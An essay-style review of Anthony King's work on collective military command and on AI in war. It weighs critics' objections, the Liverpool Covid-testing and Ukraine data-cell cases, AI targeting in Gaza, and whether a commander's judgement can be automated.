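# Anthony King on AI, decision support and the future of military command

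## King's theory that military command has become collective

Anthony King is a sociologist of war at the University of Exeter who studies how Western armies organise to fight. In *Command: The Twenty-First-Century General* (2019), he argued that generals now share decision-making with deputies, subordinates and staff. He extended that argument to artificial intelligence in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025).

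King's theory is about army divisions, which are formations of roughly 20,000 soldiers that combine infantry, tanks, artillery and supporting units, most of them grouped into brigades of about 5,000. A major general commands the division from a headquarters, which today is often a cluster of tents packed with communications equipment. The officers who work there, called the staff, gather information, write plans and coordinate the units on the commander's behalf. In the headquarters' current operations centre, staff officers follow the fighting around the clock on screens and digital maps, and they and the commander make decisions there about the battle in progress.

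### What King means by command

Armies normally define command as a kind of legal authority. Freedman's review *Command* (2019) quotes a British definition of command as the authority that "an individual in military service lawfully exercises over subordinates". Responsibility and accountability come with this authority, and a superior confers it on a particular officer. This definition makes it hard to see how command could be collective, since a single officer holds it.

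In a lecture at Oxford, King (2018) defined command as decision-making and asked why armies concentrate it in one role. He answered that thousands of soldiers who do not know each other cannot act together unless somebody has the authority to decide what they will do. Command in this sense solves a problem of organisation. If the problem changes, the solution may have to change too, regardless of who is formally in charge.

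King divides command into three functions. Mission definition is deciding what the force is to achieve, which King calls the "prime executive act" of a divisional commander. Mission management is organising and coordinating the force's activities to carry out the mission. The third function is leadership. According to *Surveying the Responsibility of Command*, a review by a US Marine major general (Mullen, 2019), King's chapter on leadership deals largely with what makes soldiers willing to fight. King's claim that command is now shared applies chiefly to mission management, so his theory depends heavily on whether the functions are really distinct. In *Command*, another review of the book, the military historian Allan Millett (2020) calls King's separation of command from leadership "a distinction without a difference". Millett may be right about leadership, but his objection doesn't affect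 the distinction between defining a mission and managing one, which is more important to King's theory.

### From scale to scope

In *Command in the Twenty-First Century*, the opening chapter of his book, King (2019) uses "command regime" to mean a way of making decisions that armies have widely institutionalised and that stays broadly stable for a long period. He identifies two regimes since 1914. Under the first, which lasted until about 1991, divisions were large but mechanically simple. They fought on narrow fronts against formations much like themselves, and most of their soldiers did broadly similar things. The difficulty was the scale of moving and supplying so many people under fire. A general with a few aides could define the mission and make most of the decisions about how to carry it out.

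In *The Twenty-First Century General*, King argues that after the Cold War the difficulty became one of scope. A division now had to coordinate ground troops, aircraft, drones, electronic and cyber operations, information campaigns, allied contingents and dealings with local politicians, over a much larger area and a longer time. Each addition requires its own decisions, as well as decisions about how it fits with everything else, which multiply faster. King borrows from Stanley McChrystal, the general who ran US special operations in Iraq from 2003 to 2008. McChrystal distinguished complicated problems, which have many parts joined in simple ways, from complex ones, whose parts interact so much that events become unpredictable. He also came to doubt his own usefulness. Officers woke him at night to approve attacks on targets about which he usually knew only what they had just told him, and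 they sometimes missed the opportunity while waiting for his approval.

King argues that one general doesn't have the time and attention to make all the decisions, and so has to distribute the authority to make them. Because the parts of the operation interact, the people who receive that authority need a common understanding of the mission and constant contact with each other. King calls the resulting group of commander, deputies, subordinate commanders and staff a command collective. He admits that the system has weaknesses and that critics find it slow and cumbersome, but he sees no other way to coordinate so many different activities.

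King notes that a First World War division on the Western Front held at most 3,000 metres, and usually less than 2,000, whereas in 2003 the enemy engaged 1st Marine Division along its entire 90-mile length as it advanced on Baghdad. The first figure is the width of a front and the second is the length of an advancing column, so the ratio between them means little, but they do show how much more of the 2003 battle lay out of the general's sight. King also reports that a divisional front had already grown to about 15 kilometres by the end of the Cold War, at least five times the First World War maximum. On his account command was still individual then, so distance alone did not produce the change to collective command.

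Staff numbers have also grown gradually. King puts the headquarters of a Western division in 1944 at about 40 people, and that of the British general Rupert Smith in the 1991 Gulf War at 150. A US divisional headquarters today can have as many as 400, though King grants that American staffs may be too large, and some officers regard staffs of this size as a fault to be corrected. This growth is good evidence that the work of command has expanded, but weaker evidence about who makes the decisions, because 400 people could in principle all prepare papers for one decision-maker.

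### The generals and their headquarters

To find out who decides, King combined histories of individual commanders with interviews and observation inside divisional headquarters. The historical cases, which Patrick Bury lists in a review for the Wavell Room, run from John Monash in the First World War through Erwin Rommel, Bernard Montgomery and Matthew Ridgway to Smith. King also included divisions that fought insurgents in Kenya, Algiers and Vietnam, and found that generals ran them in much the same individual way as in conventional war. This suggests that counter-insurgency by itself does not produce collective command.

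Montgomery, who led the British 3rd Division in France until May 1940, is a central example of the individualist regime. In Freedman's summary, he was a ruthless professional who made sure that his officers knew his orders and carried them out effectively. He is also an awkward example, because when an Oxford listener suggested that good generals had always shared the work, King replied that Montgomery's division was about as close to a command collective as the twentieth century came. Montgomery had trained his brigade commanders beforehand in a set of manoeuvres that they could execute on his order. King distinguished this from the present on the grounds that the group was tiny, perhaps five people, the front was small, and few other commanders of the time did the same. He called the whole change a transformation and expressly denied that it was a revolution.

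The contrasting case is Nick Carter, the British general who led NATO's Regional Command South from Kandahar, in Afghanistan, in 2009–2010. Carter had to combine a multinational force with Afghan security forces, information operations and political work among local leaders. A brigade headquarters was too small to do this or to sustain a long campaign, and Carter came to think that only a divisional headquarters could coordinate these efforts. He relied heavily on deputies. In *Command*, a review for *Times Higher Education*, Purdue (2019) quotes King's remark that in Carter's absence they acted "for him – or rather as him". Deputies acting as the general settle hard questions that they might otherwise refer back to him. Purdue adds that Carter still remained "the boss".

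Mullen notes that King served in this headquarters as a special adviser to Carter. This gave him access few civilians get, but it also means that one of his main examples of the new regime is a command he had helped to advise.

### How a staff comes to share a decision

The most detailed evidence concerns a planning device called the decision point, a future moment when the staff expect the commander will have to make a choice. King watched officers of the British 3rd Division produce decision points for a 2015 exercise in which the division had to attack a city held by an enemy brigade.

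The process began with the general's intent, a short written statement of the outcomes he wanted. The staff placed each outcome on a map. They then built a synchronisation matrix, a spreadsheet with time along one axis, every unit in the division down the other, and hundreds or even thousands of tasks in the cells. They printed it and hung it in the operations centre. Most of the tasks needed no further thought from the general. A few were decisive, above all the assault on the city, which could kill many civilians as well as soldiers on both sides. The staff marked the assault as a decision point and wrote down what the decision should depend on: whether the enemy was weak enough, whether refugees were in the way, and whether the division's own units were in position and fit to fight. The resulting table was too complicated, so for a later exercise the staff replaced it with about ten yes-or-no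 questions. They would recommend the attack if every answer was yes.

Much of the thinking therefore happens before the pressure comes on, which is a large part of the device's appeal. King sees it as a defence against what the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen called garbage-can decision-making, in which problems, solutions and people get mixed together and produce a more or less random choice. The device also moves authority away from the general, because once the general has approved the criteria, somebody else can check whether they have been met. King reported that the chief of the operations centre, a colonel or lieutenant colonel, frequently took a divisional decision because its criteria had been met, and he described such decisions as almost automatic. He gave a simpler case from the 101st Airborne Division in Iraq in 2003, under David Petraeus. The division's large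 helicopter moves depended on refuelling points in the desert, and if the staff found that one was not ready, Petraeus had no decision to make.

Decision points are the best support for King's theory, because they show officers below the general doing more than advising. By framing the question, choosing the criteria and reporting whether the facts satisfy them, these officers narrow what the general can reasonably decide. But, as King stated at the outset, decision points are only for routine decisions, when events are roughly following the plan. In a later exercise in the United States, the enemy wiped out 3rd Division's forces early one morning. About four hours later, the staff were still discussing Decision Point 12, a river crossing that the division no longer had the forces to make.

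Purdue asked whether a command with its decision points set in advance could end up "dictated by algorithms". King had already told his Oxford audience that the techniques were meant to build trust between people, and that war involves too much uncertainty and fear to be reduced entirely to an algorithm.

### Objections

Some of the generals King interviewed told him he was wrong. Petraeus said, "There is one commander. He is the guy." James Mattis, who had led 1st Marine Division to Baghdad, said of decision-making by boards that "the enemy will dance around you". Smith accepted that the processes King described might be happening, but said "they shouldn't be".

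King replies that Petraeus and Mattis were talking about mission definition, and that they are right about it. The commander's personality, vision and moral responsibility matter at least as much there as they ever did, possibly more, since a division's mission now has a political side that it used to lack. Mattis even set his own division's mission for Iraq, because the headquarters above him had not given him one. But to move a division some 300 miles, he needed subordinates and an operations centre that had rehearsed the advance repeatedly, explicitly to anticipate the decisions he and they would face. Mattis's officers told King both that he was utterly dominating and that he was brilliant at distributing authority. Both can be true once the functions of command are separated. Smith's objection supports King, because Smith disliked the practice but did not deny that it existed.

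As a deputy commanding general in Iraq in 2015–2016, Mullen saw some division commanders who were comfortable with decentralised decisions and others who still tried to control every detail. He concluded that the difference comes down to the commander's personality. If so, collective command is a strong tendency that a determined general can resist, and the word "regime" overstates it. *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed*, an essay from a British staff course, gives another reason for caution about the word. It argues that armies have always adjusted their command systems to cope with uncertainty, by adding layers of hierarchy or by decentralising, so the practice of command has changed in this century but the theory has not.

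Freedman, a historian of strategy at King's College London, argues that senior commanders have always ordered people to give orders to others, and asks why this should be called collective command rather than delegation. His example is Clement Attlee, who as British prime minister behaved like the chairman of a board of strong-minded colleagues and never shirked a hard decision, yet nobody would say that his office had become collective.

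King published a reply in the same journal, but he had already drawn the relevant distinction before Freedman wrote. *Mission Command 2.0* (King, 2018), first published in 2017, argues that delegation in the twentieth century meant leaving subordinates alone. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, planned his campaigns carefully and then had to give his army commanders almost complete freedom, because he could not communicate with them at the decisive moments. In 1940 Rommel drove his panzer division across France while his superiors often had little idea where he was. Commanders today stay in contact, and each is supposed to consider how a decision will affect all the others, so decisions that were once only handed down are now, in King's phrase, "collectively aligned".

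This is a real difference, and it answers part of Freedman's question. A deputy who consults neighbouring commanders and makes decisions within a plan that everyone has rehearsed is doing something Rommel did not do. But the difference seems to be one of degree, since Montgomery's drills were also a form of alignment. King's article rests on two cases, McChrystal and Mattis, which he concedes cannot prove a general transformation. One could describe the same facts as delegation with much better coordination without losing much.

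Freedman's worry about accountability is more practical. If a decision belongs to everyone, perhaps nobody will answer for its failure, or feel obliged to push it through or explain it to superiors and subordinates. He thinks that attempts at collective leadership rarely work and often end in a struggle for power. King is closer to this view than the word "collective" suggests. He told his Oxford audience that authority is distributed but responsibility is not, and in the book he accepts that generals remain the primary decision-makers. Even Millett, who suspects the scheme is "decision by committee", describes King's model generals as working through "delegated authority and undelegated responsibility". This is ordinary military doctrine, and an article in Small Wars Journal gives the American version, in which responsibility is inherent in a command position and the holder cannot pass it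 on.

King's comparison across time is more open to challenge. Freedman doubts that a division in 1916 and a division today are the same kind of unit. He cites the historian Gary Sheffield, who observed that a divisional commander on the Somme was not part of high command, the level at which generals deal with politicians, while his equivalent in Bosnia in 1997 certainly was. A fairer match for a modern division might be a First World War army, whose commander had a larger staff and more to coordinate. Freedman suspects that if King had studied platoons, the continuities would have looked as deep as the changes. King argues in his defence that even the higher commands of the last century were mostly simpler and more purely military, with politics entering only at the very top. But he also says that divisional operations have moved up towards the strategic level, which concedes much of Freedman's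 point. Some of the change he observed is in the division's job and may not apply to command in general. His sample limits the claim further, since it covers land forces in four Western countries.

A member of the Oxford audience argued that elaborate staff procedures had developed in campaigns where Western forces had overwhelming superiority, and that no matrix would have helped the Americans as Chinese troops drove them down the Korean peninsula. Purdue makes a similar point about enemies with weak conventional forces and no control of the air. King answered that the invasion of Iraq and the later exercises were conventional warfighting and showed the same pattern. These cases show that staffs share decisions when preparing for a major war, but not that they would keep doing so successfully while fighting one, and the river-crossing exercise gives reason to doubt it.

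Klitmøller and Obling (2021), in *Collective Command*, find a "surreptitious slide" in King's book from analysis of how command has worked to generalisations and prescriptions about how it ought to work. They think that King's attachment to ideas of collective leadership and complexity leads him to neglect the power struggles and tensions inside real headquarters. King told an audience at Oxford that he was only reporting what is happening, even if soldiers might not want it, and in the book he describes his aim as analysis rather than criticism of generals. The criticism still has some force. Freedman points out that in the book's opening pages King welcomes dispersed forms of power in politics at large and prefers consensus-builders to self-styled heroic leaders. A writer with that preference may be quick to see teamwork where a participant would see a power struggle. The preference does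 not refute what King observed, and the decision points are on the wall for anyone to inspect. But it does mean that he has much better evidence that decision-making is shared than that sharing it improves decisions.

King's defensible claim is narrower than the book's title phrase. In the divisions he studied, a large professional staff and empowered deputies now do much of the work of deciding how to carry out a mission, and they sometimes make the decision themselves under authority the general has granted in advance. The general still defines the mission, can withdraw that authority, and alone answers for the result.

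## How King adds AI to the collective headquarters

King's account is roughly that a general who already depends on hundreds of specialists can take on AI, and the people who understand it, without giving up command. King (2025) argues in *AI, Automation, and War* that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data at a scale and speed beyond human capacity, and will go on doing so. He expects it to help them plan, choose targets and conduct cyber operations, while people continue to command. To get this help, armies are bringing civilian technologists into their headquarters to work beside the military staff.

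Alnajar, a reviewer at Kennesaw State University, notes that the book draws on conversations with 126 people in defence, government, think tanks and the technology industry. They come from the United States, Britain and Israel, countries King chose partly because he could get access there. He tries to avoid prediction, citing the philosopher David Hume's argument that past regularities give no logical guarantee about the future, so most of the book concerns what armies have already done with AI. He offers a few tentative forecasts at the end and calls the whole work "avowedly provisional".

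### What connects the two books

King says relatively little about the connection with his earlier theory, and the index of his 2025 book has no entry for collective command. The index does include mission definition, and King still holds that commanders must define a mission that directs all their forces to a single goal. He also writes that armed forces are changing "their command hierarchies and the structure of their headquarters" to make use of AI, and that this reorganisation matters as much as the technology. In a line that Alnajar quotes, he describes commanders' decision to defer to a machine's output as "a collective human choice".

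The rest is inference, though a natural one. In *Command*, King argues that generals began to share decisions because a division had taken on too many different activities for one person to coordinate. Working with data is another such activity. It needs its own experts, who have to work closely with everyone else for the same reason that cyber officers and political advisers do. On this reading, technologists are new members of the command collective, and AI is part of the expertise they bring.

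The history gives this reading some support. In *Digital Targeting*, King (2024) traces the systematic use of data by American special forces to Stanley McChrystal's headquarters in Baghdad in 2004, where civilian experts helped to analyse the data. McChrystal is also one of King's main examples of a general who learned to distribute decisions. He therefore appears near the start of both developments, although this does not prove that either caused the other.

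### Planning tools and the comparison with maps

King's chapter on planning describes software that takes over specific staff tasks. A British programme called Spearhead includes tools that help staff officers compare possible routes across the ground, which reduces their planning work. American forces have a statistical model that predicts the results of major combat operations and a program that simulates air combat. Battle-management systems collect reports from many units and sensors and show the forces on a shared digital map. King's examples include Torch, from the Israeli company Elbit, and Ukraine's Delta.

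He also discusses Hermes, an experiment in using a large language model for military planning. Nimra Javed, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, reports that such models can generate hypotheses and combine intelligence, but that people must still interpret and oversee the results.

King compares AI in planning to the development of military map-making. A good map lets a general see ground he cannot visit and coordinate movements he could not otherwise track, but the general still decides where the army should go. Javed reads the comparison this way, treating AI as something like a digital map rather than an autonomous commander. King also thinks staff officers will become more essential.

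The comparison fits a battle-management system almost exactly, because such a system is a map, but it fits a language model less well. A map may show that a river has two bridges, whereas a language model asked for a plan may recommend one of them and give reasons. An officer short of time may then check the recommendation instead of working through the alternatives. Even an ordinary map influences decisions because its makers choose what to put on it, as happened in the better documented of King's two case studies.

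### Choosing test sites in Liverpool

In November 2020, Liverpool began offering Covid tests to everyone who lived or worked in the city, with or without symptoms. A civilian body, the city's Covid Gold Command, had authority over the programme. The army sent 8 Engineer Brigade, with over 2,000 troops and a headquarters of more than fifty officers, to help run it. The brigade could not put test centres everywhere, so its commander, Brigadier Joe Fossey, had to choose where they would do the most good.

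Fossey reduced the problem to three questions: where is Covid, where are we, and where do we need to be? He had served in Afghanistan, and at first he thought of infected people much as he had thought of the Taliban, as people hidden in a population whom he had to find. The first answers were crude because speed mattered most. The brigade worked from the city's electoral wards and used easy, obvious places where the council had already agreed access, which one officer called "a bit of a knee-jerk reaction".

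Better information came from a health data system called CIPHA. Iain Buchan, a professor of public health at the University of Liverpool, had led its design earlier that year. It linked care records for 2.7 million residents and displayed the results on dashboards in near real time. At first, the National Health Service did not want to share its data with the army, and the Ministry of Defence had to adjust its own permissions. King credits the close relationship between Fossey and Buchan with overcoming these obstacles. The brigade received totals that did not identify individuals and combined them with its own mapping tools.

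The brigade's geographic cell, a captain named Tom de Silva and a staff sergeant, both in their twenties, did most of the work of turning all this into locations. They divided the city by population density and calculated where sites were needed to reach enough people. Health officials then suggested looking at waste water, since infected people shed the virus whether or not they take a test. The waste-water data covered only some wards and left out Everton, but it showed where infections were concentrated in the areas it covered. De Silva said that it "confirmed assumptions". The cell combined the data with test results from CIPHA.

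The cell also made a "neglect map" to estimate how many people had gone longest without a test centre within fifteen minutes' walk. The map showed that the operation had favoured "the worried well and the affluent", while the largest outbreaks were in the poorest and most crowded neighbourhoods. The brigade decided to prioritise those areas. People there generally had no car, and many avoided tests because a positive result would keep them from work. The brigade calculated that a mobile site had to be within 800 metres of people's homes, and the cell measured the distance along streets instead of in a straight line. It placed sites in gyms and community centres that residents already used. After about ten days a fixed site had tested everyone nearby who was willing to come, so the brigade kept a few fixed centres and moved mobile ones around them.

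This is a good example of a shared decision. Fossey set the questions and controlled the troops, but two junior specialists changed the brigade's goal from covering the densest areas to reaching the people it had missed. They could do so only because civilians had assembled the data and agreed to share it. King concludes that "the human teams that worked together to complete a mission" were the crucial factor, rather than AI or perhaps even the data.

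Liverpool is a much weaker example of AI. King describes CIPHA as partly automated by AI, but he concedes that the brigade "did not routinely employ machine learning" to analyse its data. Most of the work he describes was reading dashboards, combining maps and calculating distances. The case supports his view of how specialists and outsiders join a headquarters, but it would support that view almost as well without any mention of AI.

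Unlike a virus, an enemy would also try to mislead the people looking for it. In Liverpool, some residents resisted testing, and Buchan received threats, but nobody planted false data or moved infections around to escape notice. King accepts that opponents can corrupt data, and points out that Israel, whose armed forces are among the most data-rich in the world, failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 despite a warning from Egypt days earlier. He says extrapolating directly from Liverpool to a military operation would be "an evidential leap".

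The operation's success is hard to measure. King first writes that over two months infection rates fell to around a fifth and hospital admissions to around a quarter. Later he writes that by mid-December case rates were down by 20 per cent and hospital admissions by 43 per cent. The periods differ slightly, but the figures are difficult to reconcile. They also describe the whole testing programme, and King does not estimate how much the better choice of sites contributed.

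### XVIII Airborne Corps and the war in Ukraine

King's other case, unlike Liverpool, involves a thinking enemy. In 2022, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps sent its forward headquarters to Wiesbaden, Germany, to take command of the Security Assistance Group–Ukraine. The group had previously coordinated training for Ukrainian forces. After the Russian invasion, it also provided logistics and intelligence support.

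King explains the corps' use of data largely through two of its commanders, Lieutenant General Erik Kurilla, who led the corps from 2019 to 2022, and his successor, Christopher Donahue. Both had served for long periods in special operations, where they saw what software could find in large quantities of data. Kurilla had used methods from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video, and he later told senior officers, "We are never going back."

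Both generals then changed their headquarters. Kurilla appointed a civilian as chief technical officer. Donahue created a data cell with civilian and military experts, and in 2022 he hired Jared Summers, a former technology executive at the oil company Exxon, to oversee it. The corps still lacked the expertise to organise all the data or write the necessary algorithms, so it relied on Palantir, an American software company that had been selling to US units since 2009. Palantir adapted software from the campaign against Islamic State to combine satellite images, public sources and intercepted communications. The Americans passed the resulting intelligence to Ukrainian commanders.

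As a result, a general, his officers, a civilian executive and an outside company all contributed to one picture of the war at the headquarters. King regards this as a real change in who belongs to a headquarters, because the contractors helped with current operations as well as supplying equipment for them. The change resembles the growth of the divisional staff that he described in *Command*, except that some of the new specialists worked for a private firm.

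King has less evidence for this case than for Liverpool, however. Much of the operation is still secret, and he reconstructs it from press reports, mainly an article by David Ignatius in *The Washington Post*, and from an interview with a US Air Force lieutenant general. He repeatedly writes that the corps "seems to have" done something. His main example is a May 2022 strike on a Russian headquarters that wounded Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff. King calls American help with this strike likely in one place and only possible in another. He gives no example of Donahue deciding something differently because of what the data cell told him.

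Both headquarters were also supporting somebody else's operation. Liverpool's civil authorities were in charge of testing, and Ukraine's leaders made the decisions about their own war. The cases therefore show staffs using data to understand a situation and, in Liverpool, to allocate their own troops. Neither shows a commander using AI to define a mission. This is consistent with King's view that AI mostly helps with work below that level, but the cases don't test whether it could also help to define missions.

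These organisations were also not typical. Fossey had learned to use data in decisions during an exchange posting at the Pentagon, Liverpool had begun planning in 2019 to pool its health data, and Kurilla and Donahue were enthusiasts with American resources behind them. Other commanders had more trouble. King reports that the US Army refused requests for Palantir's software from at least 17 brigades in the three years after 2011. In a review for *Survival*, Franz-Stefan Gady praises King for measuring AI's military value by an institution's capacity to use it rather than by how sophisticated the algorithm is. That seems the right measure, but two successes cannot show how common the capacity is. Javed reasonably asks for studies that compare how different countries adopt AI.

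### Why King prefers military-tech teaming

Many officers and scholars describe the use of AI as human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems work as teammates. King thinks this misdescribes what happens. In Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), the reviewer Ioannis Kalpouzos summarises King's objection that the phrase puts machines on an equal footing with people. King instead describes the practice as military-tech teaming, in which the teammates are officers and civilian technologists, and AI is the tool they use.

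King's argument rests on Karl Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, the mistake of treating a product as if it had powers of its own and forgetting the labour that went into it. King applies this to AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. People marvelled at the program and overlooked the work of the engineers who had built and trained it. An arms manufacturer can deliver a tank and leave, but King argues that the software and data in a headquarters need constant revision as an operation changes, so technology companies send employees forward to work with the staff. On this view, the new teammates in Wiesbaden were Summers and the civilian data experts, not the algorithm.

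King's term usefully directs attention to who maintains the software and whom they work for. In a *Foreign Affairs* review that shares the book's title, *AI, Automation, and War*, Freedman (2026) notes the armed forces' reliance on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, whose worldwide commercial interests complicate civil-military relations. This reliance also weakens the comparison with earlier staff specialists, because a staff officer answers to the general, while a contractor also answers to an employer who may want something different. Freedman had doubted that command was really collective, but he liked this book better, finding it "informative and thoughtful" and welcoming its grounding in current military practice.

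The two kinds of teaming are easy to confuse, because someone can talk about a human-machine team and still assume that a person is in charge of it. For example, in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, the military historian Kaushik Roy summarises King as saying that armies need "combined human-machine teams", which is close to the phrase King rejects.

Simona Soare, who has run experiments and simulations with armed forces, raised a more serious difficulty at the book's launch. According to the University of Exeter, she suggested that AI might soon do more than help with parts of planning or targeting. By sifting the data that reach commanders, it could shape how they think and perhaps even determine what they conclude. There is reason to take this seriously, since King himself argues that staff officers who frame the general's choices share in the decision. Software that frames those choices has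 a similar influence on the result, whether or not anyone calls it a teammate. King can reply that people built the software, chose to use it and remain responsible for what follows. He would be right about responsibility, but that doesn't establish how much of the deciding those people still do.

Alnajar supports this point with figures from King's own chapter on targeting. Before the Israeli military used a system called Gospel, it produced 50 to 100 targets a year in Gaza. With Gospel it produced 100 a day, and with another system, Lavender, 428 a day. Officers had 20 seconds to confirm that a person Lavender had selected was male before authorising a strike. Alnajar argues that at this pace people only approve what the algorithm has chosen, and that choosing to defer to a machine is different from supervising it. Alnajar also faults King for mentioning only once the concept of automation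 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and for never applying it to his own cases.

This criticism seems correct, and Liverpool helps to show why. The mapping cell there had weeks to question its data and discovered that the first sites were in the wrong places. An officer with 20 seconds cannot make a comparable check. Whether AI remains a team's tool therefore depends partly on how much time the team has to challenge its output, a factor King's label leaves out.

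## King's case that a commander's judgement cannot be automated

King argues that AI will assist commanders without replacing them. He does not set the argument out formally, but it comes to three premises and a conclusion:

- Command rests on defining a mission when much about the situation is unknown.
- Defining a mission takes judgement as well as calculation.
- Current AI finds statistical patterns and becomes unreliable when a situation differs from its data.
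- So AI can assist command but cannot exercise it.

King held in *Command* that defining the mission is the general's chief task. He applied this to AI in an interview for Intelligence Squared's *Is AI About to Automate War?* (2025), arguing that decisions about war require somebody to define what the operation is for, and that current systems cannot do that.

In his 2025 book, King separates judgement from calculation. Roughly, calculation means working out the best answer once somebody has fixed the goal, the options and the measure of success. Judgement means deciding what the goal should be, what to give up for it, and what kind of situation the force is in. American army doctrine draws a similar line between the "art of command" and the "science of control" (Wilcox and Metcalf, *AI Command and Staff*, 2026).

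In the interview, King uses examples to distinguish tasks that can be automated from decisions that cannot. The British Army could automate route planning because the problem was clearly bounded and the data were good. The Israeli system Lavender generated 37,000 targets in Gaza, but people decided how much civilian harm was acceptable in attacking them, and King considers that the strategic decision.

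The premise about AI concerns what King calls second-generation systems, which learn from large amounts of data instead of following programmers' rules. They learn which features tend to occur together and use these correlations to make predictions. They do well when new cases resemble the old ones. According to Javed's summary, King concludes from this that AI can find patterns but cannot analyse causes, assess context or make ethical judgements. War makes these limits worse because enemies try to corrupt the data. In *Digital Targeting*, King writes that AI-enabled targeting "can only be as good as its data", and infers that people will "remain essential to the effective application of AI".

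That inference only partly supports his conclusion. If somebody has to check the data, armies need people, but those people could be analysts rather than commanders. Enemies can deceive people too. Before the Hamas attack of October 2023, for example, Israel's human intelligence failed along with its sensors.

King's conclusion applies only to the near future. According to Roy, he is looking about five years ahead and is not concerned with the next 20 to 40. In *Digital Targeting*, King wrote of "the near future of the next decade". Counting from publication, the shorter forecast runs to about 2030 and the longer to about 2034. The conclusion sometimes appears without this limit, as when the University of Exeter reported the book's thesis as "AI will not automate war."

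### An invented river crossing

Suppose a force of 1,200 vehicles has to cross a river within range of enemy artillery. It has two bridges, each of which takes 100 vehicles an hour, so if it starts now it will finish in 6 hours. Engineers could build a third bridge in 3 hours, but they need the approach roads clear while they work, so the whole force would have to wait. It would then cross in 4 hours and finish at hour 7. Waiting would delay the finish by one hour but cut the time under fire by two.

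Software can find this trade-off, and with more information it can also calculate the losses. If the enemy destroys five vehicles for every hour of crossing, the force will lose 30 vehicles by starting now and 20 by waiting. It should start now only if finishing an hour earlier is worth more than 10 vehicles. Calculations about bridges can't determine how many vehicles that hour is worth, because the answer depends on why the force is crossing. On King's account, deciding this is a matter of judgement and belongs to the commander.

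But a machine given the commander's aims might be able to make this choice as well. Suppose the commander wants the force across before enemy reinforcements arrive and, within that limit, wants to lose as few vehicles as possible. If the reinforcements will arrive halfway through the seventh hour, the force should start now, because waiting would make it too late. If they will not arrive until hour 10, the force should wait the extra hour, because it would still cross in time. A machine with a good forecast could calculate this without being told what an hour is worth, because the commander already made the necessary judgement when setting the aims.

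The headquarters King studied already work partly in this way. A general approves the criteria for a decision point, and a colonel acts when the facts meet them. White (2026), in *UNTYING THE OODA LOOP*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The OODA loop is a model of military decisions in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. White thinks AI is reducing it to predicting and acting, since software can trigger an action as soon as its confidence in a forecast passes a threshold. He wants commanders to set the thresholds, test the algorithms and install automatic circuit-breakers before the fighting starts. There is no obvious reason why software could never apply a general's criteria if a colonel can.

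The commander would still have to choose the aims and rank them when they conflict. In the example, the forecast might show that starting now would leave too few vehicles to hold the far bank, while waiting would let the enemy get there first. A machine could report this and even suggest a different aim. But adopting it would change what the force is there to do, and the general might need a superior or an ally to agree. Somebody also has to notice when the original aim has stopped making sense. People can miss this, as the 3rd Division's staff did when they kept discussing a crossing after losing the forces to make it.

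Leadership would remain too. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that good commanders' emotional bond with their troops gives them an understanding of morale that software cannot replicate. That understanding matters when the general has to ask people to drive onto a bridge under fire.

Leaving only the rare, hard choices to the general poses a problem, because a general whose software handled every ordinary crossing would have had little practice when a hard one came up. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, take from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz the idea of *coup d'œil*, the capacity to grasp a whole situation quickly. They argue that commanders develop it through practice and keep it through experience.

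### Whether the technical premise still holds

King's description of AI fits the systems of about 2024 better than those of late 2026. Armies and companies now use agents, which are AI models with tools and memory that can plan, try something, look at the result and revise the plan. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and those proofs could not have been in the training data because nobody had found them. The general claim that AI fails outside its data is therefore out of date.

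These successes all involve answers that are easy to check. A computer can verify a proof and a programmer can run the code, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and quickly find out which ones worked. A general cannot fight the same battle a thousand times, may not learn for weeks whether a decision was right, and faces an enemy who responds to it. AlphaGo beat an adaptive opponent, but Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. Success on checkable tasks therefore does not show whether AI could command against an enemy who adapts and deceives. Limited practice is also a problem for human generals, who get even fewer chances than AI does.

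Hunter and Bowen (2024) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that command needs abductive logic, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete or surprising evidence. For example, a general who learns that enemy bridging equipment is moving north has to work out whether this is an attack or a trick. Machine learning relies on inductive logic, which generalises from past cases. Hunter and Bowen hold that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction, so their argument would also apply to better models.

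King infers what a system can do from how it learns, and that step is doubtful. An agent that traces an unfamiliar software fault has to propose explanations, test them and discard the ones that fail. For practical purposes that is abduction, even though the agent's training was statistical. It is uncertain whether an agent could do the same when tests risk lives or resources and an enemy has planted some of the clues.

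Wargames have not settled whether a commander's judgement can be automated. Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025, in which officers used a system called Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In one, students wrote American policy proposals after a Chinese cyber-attack. They left out Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have addressed, and the software did not prompt them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf treat this as a failure of abduction. But Taiwan is among the most familiar subjects in any discussion of conflict with China, and the students missed it too, so the omission hardly shows that a model is unable to go beyond what it has seen.

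In the other exercise, Donovan proposed a plan that ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. This was a real failure, but by a model released in 2024. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and accept that the technology has already advanced.

They also cite Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. They conclude that machines that learn from patterns cannot make such decisions well. But if there is no pattern, generals have the same problem, because they too learn from experience and history.

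King's case would be much weaker if AI repeatedly succeeded at open-ended command decisions in live combat without a large human organisation supporting it. There is no public record of this so far.

### King's use of Hume

King uses Hume's doubts about prediction against people who expect autonomous war. Hume argued that we never observe causation itself, only things that have so far gone together. In *Digital Targeting*, King concludes that "There is no evidence about the future" and that scholars who extrapolate from today's drones to tomorrow's autonomous swarms "have presumed too much". In *Robot Wars*, King (2024) objects more specifically that these scholars overestimate what swarms can do, underestimate how far swarms depend on other weapons, and wrongly assume that swarms will favour the attacker.

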